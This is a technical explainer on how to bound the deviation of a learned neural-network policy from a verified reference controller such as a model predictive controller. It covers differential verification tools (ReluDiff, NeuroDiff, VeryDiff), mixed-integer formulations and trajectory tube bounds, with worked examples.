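# Bounding how far a learned agent can deviate from a verified reference policy

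## What a deviation bound is and how to state one

A deviation bound is a limit on how far a learned agent's behavior can depart from that of a verified reference policy. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Engineers have verified that the *reference policy* has the required properties, such as staying below a temperature limit, in a stated range of situations. The *learned policy*, usually a neural network, replaces it, most often because the reference is too slow for the hardware or too cautious for the task. Most work on deviation bounds is in control engineering, where the agent runs a reactor, a power converter or a vehicle, and the equations of motion are good enough to support a proof. Machine-learning researchers now seek similar bounds for agents that produce sentences or protein designs.

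Proving properties of a neural network directly is hard, so it is often easier to prove them for a more tractable reference policy and then show that the network stays close to it. However, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) points out that small approximation errors do not in general guarantee that a controller respects its limits or stabilizes the system. Whether they do depends on the rest of the claim.

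### A network that copies a slow controller

At each step, a model predictive control (MPC) system measures the current state, which is everything about the controlled system that the next step depends on. It then uses a model to find the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective over a short horizon while staying within all limits. It applies only the first action and plans again at the next step. MPC has a well-developed theory of stability, but it has to solve an optimization problem each time.

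Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replaced a robust nonlinear model predictive controller (MPC) with a small neural network. Their system is a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per liter. The controller sets only the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, choosing a value between 1.00 and 1.50 moles per liter every half minute. The MPC took 20.73 milliseconds on average to choose an action, while the network, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, took 0.59 milliseconds. This speedup matters little when actions are half a minute apart, but it would matter for a power converter that needs a new action 10,000 times a second.

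This MPC is *robust*, meaning its designers left enough slack to keep the reactor within its limits even if every action is off by up to 0.05 moles per liter, a tenth of the input range. Alsmeier and colleagues treat the network's error as that perturbation, so the existing proof for the MPC also covers the network as long as the network's output never differs from the MPC's by more than 0.05.

The argument concerns the *closed loop*, in which the policy acts on its environment and each action changes the next observation. The next state is x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)), where π is the policy, f the model of the environment and w the disturbance. A network can perform very well on a fixed set of test inputs and still do badly in the closed loop, because its errors affect which inputs it receives next.

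If the reactor can start anywhere in a small box of concentrations and the disturbance can take any value within its limit, the *reachable set* at step ten is the set of all states the closed loop could be in after the network has run for ten steps. The *reachable tube* is the union of the reachable sets over the whole interval. These sets usually can't be computed exactly. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, note that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats the exact sets of nonlinear systems under neural control as intractable. Engineers therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set guaranteed to contain the true one and possibly larger. If the over-approximation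 contains no unsafe states, the system can't reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because they may lie in the part that the system can never reach.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. For the reactor, the states at which the MPC's planning problem has a solution form such a set, even under the permitted perturbation. Each step therefore ends in a state where the same guarantee applies, so a guarantee about a single step extends to all later steps.

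### The parts of a complete claim

To be usable, a bound such as "the network is within 0.05 of the MPC" must at least include the region where it holds. Alsmeier and colleagues laid 194,481 grid points across the permitted range of concentrations, and the MPC solver returned a strictly feasible solution at only 60,626 of them, under a third. At the remaining points the network still returns a number, but there is no reference action to compare it with.

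The claim also has to name a model of the environment and a limit on disturbances. A bound on the difference between two functions can be stated without these, but every conclusion drawn from it depends on them. Althoff and colleagues stress that a result carries over to the real system only if the model captures all of that system's behaviors. Disturbances and network error may also count against the same tolerance. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, trained a network to copy an MPC for a power converter that tolerates input errors up to 0.1, and computed the network's worst error as 0.073. That is small enough in their model, where nothing else disturbs the input. On real hardware, the converter's switching also distorts the input, and this distortion must stay within the remaining 0.027.

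The choice of distance measure matters once the action has several components. Suppose a robot arm's seven joint commands are each off by 0.1. The largest single error (the infinity norm) is 0.1, while the Euclidean length of the error (the 2-norm) is about 0.26. If the reference tolerates deviations of up to 0.2, this error is within the limit under the infinity norm but exceeds it under the 2-norm. If the components have different units, the bound must also specify how to weight them. For policies that output probabilities, the distance is typically a ratio or a divergence between distributions.

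Stating a bound also requires specifying the horizon, which may be one step, ten seconds or forever, and the strength of the claim. A *worst-case* bound covers every state in the region and every permitted disturbance. A *probabilistic* bound covers most of them and needs two numbers, the fraction covered and the confidence in that fraction. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, drew starting states at random for a two-state reactor, ran the network from each, and checked whether its action stayed within 0.0051 of the MPC's throughout the run. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that at least 99% of starting states drawn in the same way lead to a stable run within the limits. The 99% confidence allows for an unlucky sample of tests, while the 99% of starting states allows for a network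 that does fail from some of them. The proof does not cover the roughly 45 runs that broke the error bound, but the reactor did not necessarily fail in those runs.

Recent work still makes claims of this form. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) also takes the largest error along a closed-loop trajectory, but it includes errors in the whole planned sequence of actions, not just the action applied.

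| Part of the claim | Alsmeier and colleagues | Hertneck and colleagues | Schwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Robust MPC for a four-state reactor | Robust MPC for a two-state reactor | Robust MPC for a two-state power converter |
| Region | States where the MPC has a solution, estimated on a grid | States where the MPC has a solution | States where the MPC has a solution |
| Disturbance besides network error | Up to 0.001 | None | None |
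| Distance | 2-norm | Infinity norm | Infinity norm |
| Limit on action error | 0.05 | 0.0051 | 0.1 (computed worst case: 0.073) |
| Horizon | Unlimited | Unlimited, with a simpler controller near the target | Unlimited |
| Strength | Worst-case in form, resting on estimated constants | 99% of starts, 99% confidence | Worst-case, solved exactly |

The proof for the four-state reactor depends on an estimated constant, which is how steeply the MPC's action can change from one state to the next. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated this numerically at 10,000 points, so the limit of 0.05 could fail if the MPC is steeper somewhere between them. In simulation, the largest error over 16,000 evaluations was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the limit. That is reassuring, but it is a test result and should be stated separately from the bound.

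### Three things that can be bounded

*Action deviation*, written ε, is the largest difference between the two policies' outputs on the same input, taken over the stated region R:

ε = max over x in R of ‖π_ref(x) − π_learned(x)‖

The formula does not involve the environment. *Trajectory deviation* is the distance between the states the two policies reach from the same start after the same number of steps, so it depends on the environment. Both runs must also have the same disturbance, because otherwise two runs of the reference would deviate from each other. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore gave both controllers the same disturbance in each simulated pair of runs.

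The third quantity is the *violation of a safety property*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define a failure as any violation of a specification, which describes the desired behavior. We can check whether the reactor keeps its concentrations between 0.05 and 0.45 without a reference policy.

Turning a bound on action deviation into a bound on trajectory deviation requires knowing how strongly the system responds to changes in action. In the four-state reactor, a change in the feed moves the next state by at most about 0.05 times as much, so an action deviation of 0.05 displaces the state by at most 0.0025 in one step, which is two and a half times the outside disturbance. Over many steps, these displacements can accumulate or shrink, depending on whether the closed loop pulls neighboring trajectories together. Using a trajectory bound to prove safety also requires knowing the reference's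 clearance. If the reference passes two meters from a wall, a trajectory deviation of at most one and a half meters is safe, but if it passes one meter from the wall, the same bound does not prove safety.

An MPC that minimizes a cost function will often run along a limit, because the lowest-cost solutions are there, and then any deviation, however small, can violate the limit. The MPC therefore has to be designed with enough slack to cover the error of a real trained network. For the two-state reactor, Hertneck and colleagues calculated that an earlier robust design would have tolerated an action error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no trained network could have achieved, even though the theorem would have been valid.

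### Cases where the three disagree

A learned policy's outputs can be very close to the reference's and still lead to the opposite action. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, tells a pilot once a second whether to climb, descend or carry on. A network scores nine possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Suppose the reference scores "climb" at 0.501 and "descend" at 0.500, and a learned copy swaps the two scores. Each score differs by only 0.001, but the copy tells the pilot to descend instead of climb. If another aircraft is just below, this could cause a collision.

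A bound on scores does not establish that two advisories with nearly equal scores are nearly equally good, although that may be true of a well-made reference. Also, a copy that alternates between climbing and descending from one second to the next may leave the aircraft roughly level, which is worse than either climbing or descending.

The step from action to trajectory fails here because the reactor argument needs a small change in output to have a small effect, and picking the highest score destroys that property. If every score is within ε of the reference's, the two systems are certain to agree only where the highest score exceeds the next by more than 2ε. It is better to measure the difference after the choice than before it. But two different networks will normally disagree somewhere in a thin band along the boundary between choices, and someone has to show that both choices are safe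 there.

A policy can be closer to the reference and still be less safe. For example, a vehicle meets an obstacle dead ahead. The reference steers ten degrees left, the learned policy steers ten degrees right, and both get past safely. Their actions differ by twenty degrees, and their trajectories separate by at least the width of the obstacle. A third policy that steers straight ahead hits the obstacle, even though its action differs from the reference's by only ten degrees.

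Training a network in the usual way, by minimizing squared error, tends to produce the policy that goes straight on. *Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the MPC's data contain several valid answers for the same state, such a network learns their mean, which may not be a valid answer. The paper instead uses a model that can represent all the answers, but with simple sampling the robot arm could switch between answers from one step to the next, and it moved jerkily. Although each action was near one the MPC might have taken, the sequence was not near any it might have produced, so redefining ε as the distance to the *nearest* acceptable reference action does not help much.

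When a problem has multiple solutions, Alsmeier and colleagues choose one consistently as the state varies and measure deviation from it. This makes ε well defined, but it counts the other good route as an error. In other cases, the other route may be bad. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, trained networks to select the side on which a vehicle should pass each obstacle, using the sign of one output. When a neighboring obstacle closed the gap on the preferred side, networks that processed each obstacle separately still selected that side, and the vehicle stopped at the blocked gap.

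A deviation bound can be worthless outside the region where the reference is verified, even when ε is zero. Suppose the reactor's real disturbance is 0.01 instead of the 0.001 the MPC's proof assumes. The proof no longer applies, and a perfect copy of the MPC fails whenever the MPC does. The same problem arises if the reactor starts in a state where nobody has verified the reference. The learned policy's small errors can also push the state out of that region when the reference alone would have kept it inside, so the region in a comparison claim should be invariant under the *perturbed* reference.

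### When to compare and when to verify directly

The obstacle example suggests dropping the reference and asking only whether the learned policy is safe, which is sometimes the right choice. In one benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a simple car is controlled by a network that learned from an MPC teacher, but the claim to be proved does not involve the teacher. The car starts in a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, with its heading and speed each fixed to within 0.01. An error of up to 0.0001 disturbs its acceleration. Within 10 seconds it must reach a 1.2 by 0.4 box around the origin, close to the right heading and nearly at rest. A tool proves this by over-approximating the reachable set with the network in the loop.

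Direct verification needs a written specification, a model of the environment and a computation that can propagate sets of states through the network many times. It does not need a good teacher, but it misses anything the specification leaves out. The benchmark does not restrict the car's path, or what happens after ten seconds or from a start slightly outside the box. Comparison with a robust MPC, where it works, covers every state at which the MPC has a solution and has no time limit. It also keeps the network's actions near those of a controller whose other qualities, such as a low objective value, may not have been written down as requirements.

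Comparison requires a reference with proven slack, an invariant region, and a network accurate enough to stay within the slack everywhere in that region. It doesn't detect errors in the reference, and it rejects good policies that differ from the reference. For example, Schwan and colleagues approximated a second MPC for the power converter, one without designed-in slack, and found a worst-case error of 0.24 on an input that runs from 0 to 1. That error looks far too large to pass a comparison test. They then checked directly whether the MPC's own measure of remaining cost falls at every step under the network, as it must for the system to settle. The check succeeded, showing that the network was stable despite the error.

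Direct verification required solving a harder optimization problem and gave a less precise region where the guarantee holds. For the MPC with slack, the guarantee held wherever the MPC had a solution. For the MPC without slack, Schwan and colleagues could only place the stable region between an outer estimate and a very conservative inner one. So if the reference is robust, it seems sensible to try comparison first and turn to direct verification if the error exceeds the allowance. Direct verification is the better starting point when several answers are acceptable or the learned policy is supposed to improve on its teacher. For example, Marquez Julbe and colleagues' controller succeeded more often than the numerical optimization used to train it, and a comparison would have counted that improvement as deviation.

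A different method can also be used for each of the two questions. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) guarantees feasibility and convergence for the undisturbed model whatever the learned policy proposes, and uses the reference MPC only to measure how much extra cost the learned controller incurs.

Direct verification in this sense is not possible when an agent has no usable model of its environment. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from existing data from a safe policy and lets the user set a tolerable level of risk instead of a permitted deviation. The method uses the data to calculate how large the *likelihood ratio* may be, which is the probability the learned policy gives an action divided by the probability the reference gives it. The guarantee covers average loss,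 so an individual action can still be bad. Reusing the old data also assumes that the environment responds to a given action as it did before.

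## Bounding the difference between two policies' outputs

A proof needs an upper limit on the action deviation ε between a learned policy and its reference. Testing gives only a lower limit, because an untested input may produce a larger error. The average error is even less informative. In the 16,000 comparisons that Alsmeier and colleagues ran on their reactor, the largest error was about 18 times the average. When both policies are neural networks, such as an approved network and its compressed version, researchers call the search for an upper limit *differential verification*.

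### Why subtracting two ranges fails

Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting one range from the other can overestimate how much the outputs differ, because it allows the two networks to receive different inputs. For example, suppose we compare ReLU(x) = max(0, x), the function most networks in this literature use, with itself for x between 0 and 1. Each copy ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference anywhere in [−1, 1], though it is always 0. A difference of −1 or 1 would require one copy to receive x = 0 while the other receives x = 1.

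Keeping x as a symbol can give tighter bounds on the difference between two functions, but this advantage can be lost after a ReLU. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, compare 2.1x with 2x for x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a difference of [−4.1, 4.1], while subtracting the symbolic expressions gives 0.1x, and so the exact range [−0.1, 0.1]. If each function then passes through a ReLU, neither result is a straight line over the whole region. A tool that replaces each result with its numerical range, [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], gets a difference of [−2, 2.1].

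These errors grow from layer to layer. Paulsen and colleagues tested whether two leading verifiers of the time could prove that a network gives the same output as an identical copy. They joined the network and its copy into a single network that outputs their difference, but the verifiers still approximated each one separately. DeepPoly could not prove the outputs were the same however long it ran, and ReluVal timed out after several hours.

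### Carrying the difference through both networks

The ReluDiff tool pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and bounds the difference between them, layer by layer. Let a be the values entering a layer of the reference network and a′ the values entering the same layer of the learned one, with weights W and W′ and constants b and b′. Before the ReLU, the two layers' outputs differ by

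(W′a′ + b′) − (Wa + b) = W(a′ − a) + (W′ − W)a′ + (b′ − b)

The first term is the rescaled difference from earlier layers, and the other two come from the changes to this layer's weights and constants. Both networks receive the same input, so a′ − a starts at 0. If the networks are identical, every term stays at 0, and ReluDiff proves in less than a second that they agree. If the learned network is a slightly altered copy, the terms start small, and the large values common to both networks cancel before the tool approximates anything.

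A ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. If the learned neuron's input is 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the reference's, its output is 0 to 0.3 higher. When a neuron might be either on or off, ReluDiff often has to store such limits as plain numbers, which loses how the difference depends on the input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) preserves some of this dependence with sloping limits. Suppose the difference before the ReLU, Δ, is between −1 and 1. Fixed limits put the difference after the ReLU between −1 and 1 for every Δ. Sloping limits put it between (Δ − 1)/2 and (Δ + 1)/2, so when Δ is −1, the upper limit is 0 instead of 1. Later layers can also cancel terms that contain Δ.

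Paulsen and Wang illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. They make a compressed copy by rounding its weights to whole numbers, and let each input range from −2 to 2. Bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the bounds puts the difference in [−21.83, 21.12]. ReluDiff narrows this to about [−3.11, 2.56], and sloping limits narrow it to [−1.97, 1.42]. The NeuroDiff tool can also give the difference at a hidden neuron its own symbol, so that errors introduced there can partly cancel later. One such symbol narrows the range to [−1.65, 1.18], half as wide as ReluDiff's.

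If the bound is still larger than the permitted ε, both tools split the input region in two and try again on each part. Splitting helps because fewer neurons switch between on and off within a smaller region. ReluDiff uses the difference between the two networks' gradients to choose which input to split, since the input that most affects each network's output may have little effect on the difference. It also tests sample inputs, and a single input for which the outputs differ by more than ε disproves the claim.

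ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition, while no other tool proved more than 413. NeuroDiff was later up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate on 49 networks. Newer tools have outperformed both, but most still track the difference through both networks together, layer by layer.

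### Zonotopes and the current tools

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines the lockstep method with *zonotopes*. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a center plus multiples of shared symbols that each lie between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5e₁. Multiplying by weights is exact, and terms in e₁ can cancel when we subtract one network's values from the other's.

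The ReLU again makes the bound loose. For x between −1 and 1, a standard approximation of ReLU(x) is 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e₂, where e₂ is a new symbol for the approximation error. A second copy of the network gets a separate symbol, e₃. Subtracting one approximation from the other leaves 0.25e₂ − 0.25e₃, which can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5 because the separate symbols don't capture that the two errors are equal.

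Teuber and colleagues therefore propagate a third zonotope for the difference, starting from 0. Each neuron in a pair may be always on, always off or able to switch, which gives nine combinations. Six need no further approximation of the difference, and the other three add one symbol each. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) computes a difference of exactly [0, 0] in an example with two copies of a small network. It then applies the technique to a different problem, in which one network receives two inputs.

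In their main experiments, Teuber and colleagues tested for *ε-equivalence*, which means that the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the region. They compared their tool, VeryDiff, with NeuroDiff and with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The second network in each pair was usually a pruned version of the first, with some connections or neurons removed.

| Networks | Compared with | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Median speedup |
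|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digit recognition | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| Digit recognition | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

The speedups cover only queries that both tools solved, and the 517-fold speedup may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there refining limits on individual neurons. The gain in proofs is more reliable. When Teuber and colleagues turned off only VeryDiff's difference zonotope, the number of digit-recognition proofs fell by a factor of about 15.

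VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples than α,β-CROWN in the digit networks, 62 against 110. An engineer who suspects that the bound is false should therefore start with a tool that searches for violations. VeryDiff is also not guaranteed to reach an answer, because it refines the problem only by splitting the input region. Its advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights move further apart.

Another limitation is that the digit proofs cover only small changes to particular images, while a deviation bound for a policy has to hold throughout the region where the reference is verified. An engineer can cover that region with boxes and prove the bound in each when the policy has a handful of inputs, but thousands of inputs would require far too many boxes.

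### Quantized, pruned and fine-tuned networks

Quantization stores a network's numbers as small integers by rounding each value and then clamping it to the permitted range. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, approximate both steps together instead of one after the other, which halves the number of new symbols. They also tried adding constraints to the zonotopes, such as that an output can't be negative. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the constrained version gave error bounds 70–85% narrower on average than a lockstep method from QEBVerif, an earlier tool for quantized networks, and took 65–80% less time.

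These averages are for the two smallest input regions they tested. On larger regions, QEBVerif's method gave tighter bounds. One would expect this from the ReluDiff examples, because Debbas and colleagues propagate the original and quantized networks separately and subtract at the end. Each network's range grows with the region, and much of it may no longer cancel. The version without constraints was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif's method and still gave usable bounds, so it seems a good first check.

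Pruning can remove whole neurons, leaving some neurons without counterparts. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, fill each gap with a dummy neuron that always outputs zero. They present this as overcoming the limits of earlier tools, although Paulsen and Wang had already pointed out that setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero has the same effect. SimCert's larger change is that its claim covers at least a fraction γ of the inputs instead of the worst case. Li and colleagues argue that the worst-case requirement is too strict, because one rare input is enough to reject a useful compressed network. It also doesn't distinguish a network that exceeds ε on 0.5% of inputs from one that exceeds it on 10%.

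The tool first finds linear limits on the difference, then uses a probability inequality to bound how often the difference stays within ε. In one example, ε is 0.5, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only a variable's range, gives a lower bound of 13.9%. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and raises the bound to 23.6%. This is still very loose, because the linear limits directly show that the difference stays within 0.5 for any x above about −0.56, which is 78% of the inputs. The direct calculation is easy with one input but much harder with many, so the inequality may still be worth using when there are many inputs.

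For a policy, the fraction γ also depends on how the inputs are weighted. The inputs a policy receives are rarely spread evenly over the region, so even if γ is 99% of the region's volume, a closed loop could still spend most of its time in the remaining 1%.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes differential verification from *incremental verification*, which reuses work from verifying a network to verify a modified version more quickly. Incremental verification can show that both networks satisfy the same property without showing that their outputs are close. *MUC-G4* (2025) applies it to compressed networks and finds that parts of the original proof carry over better to quantized networks than to pruned ones.

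*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a fine-tuned model's weights differ from a trusted base model's only in a permitted way. The change can be limited in size, rank or number of altered weights, and the proof doesn't reveal the weights. This helps guard against secret tampering, but it doesn't provide ε. A low-rank change can be arbitrarily large, and later layers can amplify even a small change. If ten layers can each double a difference, 0.001 can become about 1. Bounding the difference in actions still requires propagating the permitted weight changes through the network.

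### When the reference is an optimizer

An MPC has no layers to pair with those of a network, so the lockstep method doesn't apply. One alternative is to measure the error at many points and limit how much it can grow between them. This requires a *Lipschitz constant* for each policy, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) derives a bound of this kind:

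error at x ≤ largest error at the training points + (L_MPC + L_NN) × distance from x to the nearest training point

Suppose the two constants add up to 4, the largest error at the training points is 0.01, and the reference tolerates an error of 0.05. Every state must then be within 0.01 of a training point. If distance is the largest difference in any one concentration, a grid with 21 points per axis is enough for four concentrations that each span 0.4, or 194,481 points in total. The same grid for six concentrations would have about 86 million. Engineers can calculate the constant for an MPC with a linear model, but they often have to estimate it for a nonlinear one, as with the four-state reactor. The result is then not strictly a proof.

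Schwan and colleagues avoid the grid by writing both policies as constraints in a single optimization problem and asking a solver for the input where they differ most. This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which all the constraints are linear but some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a single neuron u = max(0, x), where x lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit h, the constraints are

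u ≥ 0, u ≥ x, u ≤ x − l(1 − β), u ≤ hβ, with β either 0 or 1

If β = 1, the third constraint becomes u ≤ x, which together with u ≥ x forces u = x. If β = 0, the fourth becomes u ≤ 0, which together with u ≥ 0 forces u = 0. The four constraints therefore reproduce the neuron exactly, and β indicates whether it is on. The limits l and h must be valid for every input in the region. Interval or zonotope propagation can supply them, and these approximate methods also speed up the exact one when they give tighter limits, because the solver can then rule out more combinations early.

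The MPC needs a similar trick. If its model and limits are linear and its cost is quadratic, a set of equations and inequalities called the KKT conditions identifies its optimal plan exactly. All but one kind of these conditions are linear. The exception requires that, for each limit, either the plan reaches the limit or the limit has no influence on the plan. A variable that is 0 or 1 records which case holds, and a large constant M switches off the constraint for the other case. If M is too large, it can cause numerical errors, so Schwan and colleagues calculate a tight value beforehand.

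The solver then maximizes the largest component of the difference between the two actions. It returns the exact ε, rather than an over-approximation, and the input where it occurs. Solving two more problems per action component gives the largest error in each direction, which is useful if the system tolerates too much control input better than too little.

Schwan and colleagues used this method to compute the two worst errors for their power converter, 0.073 for the MPC designed with slack and 0.24 for the one without. The converter's states are current and voltage, and its input is the fraction of each switching cycle for which the switch is on. The network that copies the MPC with slack has two hidden layers of 50 neurons and was trained on 5,000 samples. This network alone adds about 100 binary variables, which allow around 10³⁰ on-off patterns, but the solver can discard large groups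 of patterns without checking each one.

The error of 0.24 occurs at zero current and a voltage of 6.79, which is close to the upper voltage limit of 7 and far from the target of 5. The learned controller with this error also ran on an inexpensive microcontroller, where it took at most 27.5 of the available 100 microseconds to compute an action. During a startup test, both current and voltage stayed within their limits.

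On a workstation using 32 threads, solve time grew exponentially with both the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons per layer. It also grew with the MPC horizon, because a longer horizon adds constraints and therefore binary variables. The number of states doesn't directly add binary variables. Finding the largest error was faster than checking stability directly for small networks, but slower for larger ones, even though the stability check is nominally the harder kind of problem. Schwan and colleagues considered the times manageable, and noted that a statistical method had needed roughly 500 hours on a problem of similar size.

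All this computation happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the controller down. A more serious limitation is that the method only handles linear models with quadratic costs, which excludes the chemical reactor. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) extends the search for a worst-case starting state to nonlinear systems, but it checks an MPC that may return a plan that isn't globally optimal, rather than a network trained to copy an MPC.

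### Continuous and discrete actions

For continuous actions, such as a feed concentration or a steering angle, ε-equivalence is the natural requirement, because a robust reference states its tolerance as a limit on error in the control input. For discrete actions, *top-1 equivalence* is more relevant. Two networks are top-1 equivalent on a region if they give the highest score to the same action for every input in that region. Neither property implies the other. Even when ε is tiny, the top-scoring action can change, as in the VerticalCAS example. Conversely, a copy of a network that doubles every score always chooses the same action as the original, but the ε between them may be very large.

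Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent or top-1 equivalent is *coNP-complete*. Teuber and colleagues proved this for top-1 equivalence, and the result for ε-equivalence is older. Running both networks on a proposed counterexample quickly shows whether it is real, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every pair of networks whether a counterexample exists. This is a worst-case result, and networks with nearly the same weights are often much easier to compare, as the lockstep results show.

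Tightly bounding the difference made VeryDiff slower at checking top-1 equivalence. If the reference scores "climb" and "descend" equally on some input, even a tiny difference in the wrong direction changes the learned policy's choice, so a bound on the difference can't rule out a disagreement unless it excludes that direction entirely. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification however it represents the difference. They also think top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove over large regions, because pruning inevitably moves the boundaries between choices.

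They therefore propose a weaker property, *δ-top-1 equivalence*, which requires the networks to agree only where the reference's confidence is at least δ. Confidence is measured by softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the top action has confidence δ, its score exceeds every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves the inequality behind the earlier rule that the two policies must agree where this gap exceeds 2ε. At 90% confidence, a bound of ε = 1 on the difference in scores therefore guarantees that both policies choose the same action.

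The gap condition is exact for two actions but looser for more. With nine actions, as in VerticalCAS, a top score 2.2 above all the others can correspond to a confidence of only 53%. The verifier then has to prove agreement on some inputs that the property doesn't cover. The check is still sound, but it can fail to prove a property that holds.

Teuber and colleagues tested δ-top-1 equivalence on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries both tools solved, VeryDiff had a median speedup of about 325×. α,β-CROWN gave guarantees for only 10 of the networks. It matched VeryDiff on three of these, but both tools needed δ = 0.9999999, which limits the guarantee to inputs where the reference is almost certain.

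So for a policy that chooses from a list of actions, δ-top-1 equivalence seems the more practical target, provided that δ is low enough to cover most of the situations that matter. But δ refers to the reference's confidence, which the system doesn't compute in operation if the learned policy has replaced the reference to save time. A bound on the scores avoids this problem because the 2ε rule also applies to the gap between the learned policy's own top two scores, which the system can check at every step without running the reference.

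## From output error to a tube around the reference trajectory

A bound ε on action deviation covers a single step. Bounding the trajectory deviation requires working out how much the per-step errors can accumulate over many steps.

### How the gap changes at each step

Let e(k) be the trajectory deviation after k steps, with the same start and the same disturbances for both policies. To bound the next gap, imagine a third run in which the reference takes over for one step from the learned policy's current state. The learned run and the imagined run start together and take actions that differ by at most ε, so they end at most L·ε apart, where L is the most the next state can change per unit change in the action. The imagined run and the reference run both follow the reference, but from states e(k) apart. They end at most ρ·e(k) apart, where ρ is the *contraction rate* of the reference's closed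 loop. Adding the two distances gives

e(k+1) ≤ ρ·e(k) + L·ε

Since e(0) = 0, the gap after k steps is at most L·ε·(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(k−1)). If ρ is below 1, this sum never exceeds

L·ε/(1 − ρ)

The learned trajectory therefore stays within a tube of this radius around the reference trajectory, for as long as the system runs.

For example, the system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) grows by 20% per step when u = 0. The reference policy u = −0.7x turns it into x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), so ρ = 0.5. The action enters with coefficient 1, so L = 1. If ε = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, and never exceeds 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. No smaller radius would work, because the learned policy u = −0.7x + 0.05 differs from the reference by 0.05 at every state. Starting from 0, it drives the state toward 0.1, while the reference stays at 0.

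With a weaker reference, u = −0.15x, the closed loop is x(k+1) = 1.05x(k). The same ε allows a gap of 0.05 × (1.05⁵⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 10.5, after 50 steps. Halving ε delays reaching that gap by only about 13 steps. A loop with ρ above 1 can still have a useful bound over a short horizon, but making the network more accurate is an inefficient way to extend that horizon, and reducing ρ first seems better.

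For the four-state reactor, L·ε is at most 0.0025. If its closed loop shrank every gap by 10% per step, the tube would have a radius of 0.025, a sixteenth of the width of the permitted concentration range.

### Keeping the tube inside the verified region

This argument appears circular. Verification established the bound ε only on some region, but the derivation uses it at the states that the *learned* policy visits. The tube limits where those states are, but calculating the tube requires assuming that the bound holds at them.

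Induction solves this problem if the whole tube lies inside the region. Both runs start in the same state, so the learned run starts inside the tube. If the learned run is inside the tube at step k, then ε applies there, and the inequality implies that the run is also inside the tube at step k+1. We therefore use ε only at states already shown to be in the region.

For a nonlinear system, ρ also depends on the region. Suppose the reference's closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.2x(k)², with L = 1, and the reference starts within 0.5 of zero, so that it stays there. Between −R and R, the slope is at most 0.5 + 0.4R, which serves as ρ. With ε = 0.05 and R = 1, ρ is 0.9 and the tube has radius 0.5, so the learned state stays within 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 of zero and the tube just fits in the region. With R = 0.75, ρ is 0.8 and the radius is 0.25, so the tube is half as wide and again just fits. With R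 = 0.7, the tube extends outside the region and the proof fails. If ε is above about 0.056, no choice of R works.

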